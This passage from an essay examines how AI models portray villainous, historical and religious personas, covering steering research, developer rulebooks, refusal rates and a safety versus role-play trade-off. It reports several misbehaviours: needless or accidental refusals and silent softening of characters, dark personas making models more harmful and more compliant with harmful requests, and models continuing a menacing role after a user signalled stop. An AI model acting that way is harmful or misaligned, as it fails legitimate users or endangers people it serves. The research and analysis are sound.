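The results for Machiavellianism matched the human pattern less closely. In people, the trait was associated with endorsing harm for a greater good but had almost no separate association with endorsing plainly wrong harm. The Machiavellian models became much more likely to endorse both, and the rate for plainly wrong harm rose more, from 22% to 54%. Machiavellian people usually harm others to gain something, but these models had become more harmful in general, which resembles the overshoot from prompting.

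The training also made the models worse at following instructions and less useful in general, because they had overfitted to the short answers they were trained on. Lulla and colleagues tested the models only with single questions, so the study doesn't show whether the traits would last through a conversation.

The third option is to alter a model's internal activity while it runs. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as evil and flattery. Strengthening a direction brought out the trait, and measuring activity along it could reveal changes in the model's character during training. Intervening while the model ran could reduce its general ability, so the researchers developed a way to limit unwanted changes during training instead.

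*The Assistant Axis* (2026), from Anthropic, steered models away from the Assistant along an axis that measures how closely a persona resembles it. This made the models more likely to adopt other identities, but strong steering often made them speak in a mystical, theatrical style. This suggests that some of the theatricality in dark personas comes from their distance from the Assistant rather than from the character's values. Keeping activity along the axis within its usual range made the Assistant steadier, which is useful for preventing dark behaviour but not for simulating a scheming character in a novel.

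*Open Character Training* (2025) reports the best stability of these methods. It trained three open-weight models on eleven personas, one of them malevolent. The trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters made by prompting or by altering the models' internal activity, and the models' general ability hardly changed. Training a character therefore does not inevitably cause the usability problems that Lulla and colleagues found. But a stable persona can still be a caricature, and no study seems to have compared a character trained this way with real people who have the same trait.

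Changing the model can make a trait last longer and affect more of the model's behaviour, but the evidence so far does not show that it makes a Machiavellian character easier to tell from a sadistic one. For someone who needs one convincing character, a detailed prompt carries less risk than changing the model, because deleting the prompt removes the character.

### Why the same traits look muted in a scene

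These results seem to conflict with the finding that models play villains less faithfully than heroes. Much of the conflict comes from how the tests are scored. A model can get the highest possible Machiavellianism score by agreeing strongly with every cynical statement, and it can answer a dilemma with only a yes or a no. Extreme answers score high on both, but playing a villain in a scene takes strategy, because the character has to deceive someone who is listening.

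A model playing Pike, the guardian who gambled away his niece's inheritance, can simply agree on a questionnaire that it is wise to keep secrets, but in the scene it has to keep one while Clara asks questions. Like the personas in the dilemmas, the fairy queen who shouted at the king she was supposed to seduce was hostile in a general way and had no plan of her own. Overshoot and muting could therefore both occur because the model has a strong general concept of a bad person but a weak one of what the particular character wants.

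People show a similar gap between questionnaires and conduct. *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced than expected* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study in which people with darker traits described themselves as more toxic online, but the researchers found no measurable link between those traits and toxicity in 57,000 of the participants' Reddit comments. A high questionnaire score is weak evidence of how anyone will write, so it is less of a contradiction than it seems when a model with extreme scores writes a mild villain.

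However, the test format can't explain everything. RoleCDE also offered two fixed options, yet most models kept to conventional values. GPT-4.1 often did too, although it overshot in the study by Wubuli and colleagues. The most likely reason is that RoleCDE's prompt didn't specify which values should take priority, whereas a highly Machiavellian persona indicates which way to lean on every question.

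Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language in particular. If so, that would widen the gap, because a model can endorse a betrayal in a dilemma by answering "yes", without writing anything deceptive.

A direct test would have the same model portray the same character in both formats, first giving Pike's verdicts on a set of dilemmas and then writing his scene with Clara. At least one dilemma should let Pike ruin a stranger who has nothing he wants. A faithful Pike would leave the stranger alone, because he is selfish and there is no money in it. If the model has him ruin the stranger and then confess to Clara, it has made him too malicious in the dilemma and too mild in the scene.

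## Telling intended limits from accidental ones

When a model refuses to write Pike's scene, or has him confess to Clara, the novelist can rephrase the request, try another model or accept the limit. Her best choice depends on whether the developer intended that result. A clearer request may work if post-training made the model overcautious by accident. If the developer has forbidden what she asks for, rewording it is usually wasted effort and can occasionally get someone hurt. Several large developers publish rules for their models' behaviour, so she can often check.

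### What OpenAI lets users change

The Model Spec is OpenAI's rulebook for its AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the October 2026 revision puts faithfulness to human intent first and keeps most rules as defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that the red lines and the order in which some instructions override others had not changed.

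An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), defines that order. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developers can change the rules at the next level, and users can change those at the level below by asking explicitly. Guidelines are at the bottom, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The table applies the 2025 rules to some roles a user might request.

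| Request | Level of the rule | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|---|
| A pirate who swears | Guideline | The persona is reason enough |
| A comedian who mocks the user's own baldness | User | The model complies if the user asks |
| A very gory death in a novel | System | The model may write it where an artistic context makes it appropriate |
| A speech that demeans an ethnic group | Root | The model may depict such views only in a critical or educational context, without endorsing them |
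| A pamphlet recruiting for ISIS | Root | The model refuses, even if the user would accept a disclaimer |

The fourth row causes the most trouble for historical personas. The rule on gore has an exception for art, but the rule on hateful content doesn't mention fiction, and it calls for "an objective point of view". A letter in which a Jamaican planter of 1820 defends slavery is not objective, so an OpenAI model that refuses to write it may be following its rules. The user can supply the context by explaining that the letter is for a history course and asking for a note after it on how abolitionists answered these arguments. Because the note is separate, the letter can still express the planter's views unchanged.

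OpenAI also counts needless refusals as violations. In one of its examples, the model should write a classified ad for a roommate even though the ad excludes parents. When a user's purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume a good one, and it should never question the user in order to decide whether to refuse. So if an OpenAI model asks a novelist why she wants a murderer character, that limit is probably accidental.

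Intended limits also tend to be visible to the user. In OpenAI's examples, when a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, the model says that it can't be explicit and then writes a milder version. When another user asks for a roommate ad that excludes white people, the model explains that it has left out the exclusion. Unannounced softening, such as Pike's sudden honesty, doesn't fit this pattern.

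### Religion and contested values

According to Constantin, the revised Spec allows the model to take a side when a user asks it to, and otherwise calls for an objective approach. That permits an answer from within a faith. Wingate and colleagues found that the Spec barely mentioned religion in early 2026, so the model's tendency toward therapeutic answers is probably not a policy.

In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI comes close to forbidding substitution, warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out that a harder choice would better serve the user's deeper commitments, but it must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

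This is relevant to the Catholic who was their dying father's medical proxy and asked GPT-5.6 Terra to set the faith aside. Under the new passage, a model could remind the user that they had wanted to live by their faith, and then answer the question as asked. Terra left out the reminder, but FaithfulBench would probably have marked down the secular answer even with one. The benchmark's standard for firmness against this kind of push is higher than OpenAI's, so a low score does not prove that the model failed by accident.

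### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on fixed rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. The constitution compares Claude to a good actor, who makes ethical choices about which parts to play and whose own values stay constant. Its honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it plays a role the user has set up or explains what a religious teaching means to its believers. Claude may therefore voice Pike's lies to Clara as long as it is honest with the novelist.

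This approach gives users less to look up. If Claude plays one villain but refuses to play a similar one, both decisions could reflect the judgment Anthropic wants, so the user can't easily show that the refusal was a mistake. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, an encyclopedia article, cites a Lawfare analysis arguing that the constitution's significance would depend partly on how much it changes the model's behaviour.

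Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that under it a model should fail a task rather than work around a rule. A model trained this way might abandon a role more readily than an OpenAI model. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it can't explain any refusal users met in 2026.

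### When models break their developers' rules

A published rule is only a rough guide to what a model will do. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how the models should behave, using each developer's own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. This method could miss some violations, because a judge may misread a rule in the same way as a model from the same developer.

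OpenAI tests its models with prompts written for each part of the Spec. Each prompt has a short rubric that gives the judge the crux of the case, and each was reviewed by at least one researcher. OpenAI found that the rubrics made the judging more accurate, although in theory the Spec alone should be enough. A novelist who reads the Spec to learn whether a scene is allowed has no rubric, and so may misread the Spec too.

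OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version of the Spec as covering all the reasons for which OpenAI wants its models to refuse. If that is still the aim, a refusal that matches no rule in the Spec is probably an accident. It could still be deliberate, because OpenAI also has usage policies and can add precautions outside the model, such as blocking particular requests.

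Repeating a request also helps show whether a refusal is intended. A model that refuses to write Pike three times in ten and complies the other seven is unlikely to be applying a fixed prohibition. In that case the novelist should restate the purpose, say what the scene leaves out, and try again. If the model keeps making Pike confess, another may suit her better, since models differ widely in how well they play villains. When a root rule does apply, she can still consider whether the scene needs the forbidden part.

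### How often models refuse a persona

In 2024 Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues reported in *Divine LLaMAs* that models refused far more often when given a Jewish or Muslim persona than one of another religion. Those models are now obsolete, and there seems to be no comparable count of refusals for the leading models of late 2026 with religious, historical or offensive personas.

The newer evidence on refusal is indirect. In Kadous and colleagues' 2026 examples of bad advice to believers, the model mostly answered willingly but wrongly. This suggests that refusal now matters less than substitution, at least when a model is advising a believer rather than playing one. GPT-5.5 gave evasive answers to moral questions when it had no persona, and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in a test designed to provoke failures, so neither result gives an ordinary refusal rate.

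A user can measure the difference between personas directly. She might ask a model to describe, as an Orthodox Jew, a Sunni Muslim and a Methodist, how each prepares for a religious holiday, and repeat each request many times. The question is harmless, so if the model refuses the Muslim and not the Methodist, the difference is almost certainly an accident. She needs enough repetitions to see it. If a model refuses 10% of the time, the chance that 20 attempts produce no refusal is

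0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so one such test in eight would miss the problem.

### Convincing villains and safe output

A developer who wants a model to play villains better may have to accept some unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues studied this trade-off in *The Rise of Darkness*. They begin with two versions of a game in which the user talks to the Joker, the murderous Batman villain. He gives detailed bomb-making instructions in one version and talks about his philosophy and motives in the other. Both advance the story, but only the first would help someone make a bomb.

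To find out whether the trade-off is general, Tang and colleagues compared nine models on a test of safety and a test of role-play. If *S* and *U* are a model's average scores on the two tests, put on a common scale, they calculated

safety share = *eˢ* / (*eˢ* + *eᵁ*) and role-play share = *eᵁ* / (*eˢ* + *eᵁ*)

These shares always add up to 1, so one falls whenever the other rises, even if a model improves on both tests. Comparing them therefore can't show a trade-off. The experiment with villains in the training data is better evidence, because role-play improved as safety got worse.

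Their remedy has two stages. In the first, two other models score every training example, one for safety and one for role-play, and the researchers put both scores before the reply. The new model learns to predict suitable scores for a character and a question before it answers. The Joker, for example, is meant to get a high safety score for a question about explosives and a lower one for a question about his childhood.

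The second stage adds practice on dangerous combinations of villain and question. GPT-4 wrote a library of typical exchanges for each villain, and *G* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a user's question resembles them. The researchers then drew a weight for safety at random from a bell curve centred on

average weight = *w*min + (*w*max − *w*min) × sigmoid(*k*(*G* − 0.5))

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *k* controls how steeply. At *G* = 0.5 the average weight is halfway between its minimum and maximum. Role-play gets the remaining weight, so safety counts for more the closer a question comes to what the villain usually does. The model wrote 20 replies to each of 4,886 such questions, and the researchers trained it further on the safest.

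| Model | Training | Role-play | Villains' social behaviour | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 8B | First stage | 0.618 | 0.396 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3 8B | Both stages | 0.633 | 0.376 | 0.649 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.543 | 0.645 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | First stage | 0.711 | 0.551 | 0.680 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Both stages | 0.644 | 0.503 | 0.722 |

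The first stage improved every score for both models, so a small model can become both safer and more convincing. The second stage made both models safer still, but Mistral then played its characters worse than it had after ordinary fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach maintains role-play, but the full method did so only for Llama.

The safety column is also narrow. It averages scores on offensiveness and bias from multiple-choice questions, and neither measures whether the Joker would give a user a dangerous recipe. A method that reduces offensive language may soften harmless answers without preventing dangerous ones. Something similar happens in the researchers' own example of success, where a user asks the Joker whether he feels remorse and he replies, "I never target innocent lives for fun". The user had not asked for help with anything, so the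 answer softens the Joker's values without making anyone safer.

Developers have a reason to be wary of having models play villains. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing-but-Doing* that malicious personas made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, while benign personas made them safer.

### Arguments for and against full fidelity

The historical argument for fidelity is that softened answers can teach false history. A pupil who meets a regretful Himmler may conclude that the organisers of the Holocaust knew they were doing wrong. But at Posen, the real Himmler praised his men for having remained decent. How anyone could have believed that is one of the most important things to learn about him, and a repentant chatbot hides it. The same applies to research on prejudice, as Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue about their Victorian model.

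Novelists need models to reproduce values faithfully because a plot suffers when its villain can't scheme. Believers have a stronger claim to that fidelity. When a model's output presents a Muslim's religious duty as a personal preference, it replaces his judgment on a matter that is his to decide, usually without any notice of the change.

Propaganda is the hardest case for this view because the words themselves do the harm. A new speech that captured Himmler's convictions well enough to instruct a historian could also recruit neo-Nazis once someone deleted the disclaimer. OpenAI's rule against the ISIS pamphlet is based on this risk. The historian also loses less than it seems, since the Posen speech survives and a model can explain it. OpenAI lets its models quote short pieces of extremist propaganda if they identify them as propaganda and criticise them, and lets them translate or summarise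 sensitive text that the user supplies. But no archive contains Pike's conversation with Clara, so the novelist loses the whole scene if a model refuses to write it.

A different objection is that a chatbot speaking for the dead attributes words to them that they can't disown. Anne Frank never described her own death, and if a chatbot does so in her voice, pupils may later remember the words as hers. Writing as an invented person from the same time and place avoids most of this problem, which is one reason to choose a landowner of County Galway rather than the Duke of Wellington. If the named person matters, the model can quote what they wrote and keep its own reconstruction separate.

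The remaining objections concern harm to living people. In the study by Ghate and colleagues, some models kept playing a menacing role after the player signalled them to stop. Religious advice can also endanger someone. In Chao's example of the spouse who feels unsafe at home, a model that held to the strictest reading of the church's teaching on submission, without mentioning safety, might be faithful to some version of the tradition and still get the spouse injured.

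### Voicing a value or helping someone act on it

Most arguments for fidelity require only that a model voice a value, while most arguments against it concern real help in acting on one. A practical test is to remove the character's name and the story from the answer and see what a reader could do with the rest. The model has voiced a value if only a person's beliefs and feelings remain, but it has given help if the rest includes a recipe, a workable plan, a ready-made pamphlet or a decision for a living person.

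Help is not wrong in itself. Telling a Sabbatarian grocer to close his shop on Sundays helps him act on his beliefs, and he is the one who loses the trade. So when an answer gives help, the next question is who could be hurt and whether they have chosen the risk.

| Request | What fidelity requires | Where real help begins |
|---|---|---|
| A slaveholder's defence of slavery | His reasons, stated with conviction | Racist persuasion aimed at readers today |
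| A strict religious ruling | The verdict, its force and its grounds | At once, because the believer will act on it |
| A poisoner's monologue | Her motives, her patience and her excuses | A usable method |

The planter of 1820 might write to a cousin in Bristol, "I bought these people under English law, and the sugar in your abolitionist's tea pays the King's duties." Nobody can act on that sentence now. He should not add that posterity may judge him harshly, because that would soften his view and give him hindsight. He would also claim that Africans were unfit for freedom, and a historian who leaves that out has a false picture of him. A racist could use that claim today, so the test gives only a judgment of degree here. A letter about one estate, its debts and its opponents is hard to reuse, but a model has good reason to refuse an essay on the natural inferiority of a race, which is easy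 to reuse whatever date is at the top.

Giving a religious ruling already helps the person who asked for it, so the remaining question is what harm it could do. If the model tells the man with the Friday client call that he is obliged to attend congregational prayer, he may have an awkward talk with his manager. He asked for the ruling and will bear the consequences himself, so the model has no reason to soften it. When the danger is physical, the tradition itself often provides for it. A Muslim with diabetes may ask whether he has to fast in Ramadan. The Qur'an allows the sick to postpone the fast, so a model that simply orders him to fast is caricaturing the tradition, and a faithful answer would send him to a doctor as well as a scholar. The spouse in the unsafe home needs more than the tradition's own provisions, so the model should put safety first and say plainly that it is doing so.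 It can then explain what the church teaches, including any limits the church sets on submission, without presenting its own concern as doctrine.

The poisoner is the simplest of the three cases. Suppose a novelist invents Mrs Garland, who has been poisoning her husband all winter while the neighbours admire her nursing. "They bring me soup," she might say, "and tell me I'm a saint." The monologue can dwell on her contempt for him, her pleasure in their praise, and the years she thinks he owes her. If a model makes her break down and confess, it has failed the novelist in a way OpenAI didn't intend. OpenAI does intend the model to withhold the substance, the dose and ways to escape detection. Leaving these out doesn't weaken the scene, since Mrs Garland has no reason to explain her method to herself.

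The user's stated purpose can also change how a model should respond. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it for someone who is curious but refuse someone who says he is building the bomb. Similarly, a model that would write Mrs Garland's monologue for a novelist should stop if the user says she wants her own husband dead.

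Tools can also turn a performance into a real act. Mowshowitz quotes a root rule in the revised Spec that requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. If a model playing Pike can send email, Pike may still plot against Clara's inheritance as cleverly as the novelist likes, but the model should not email a real bank.
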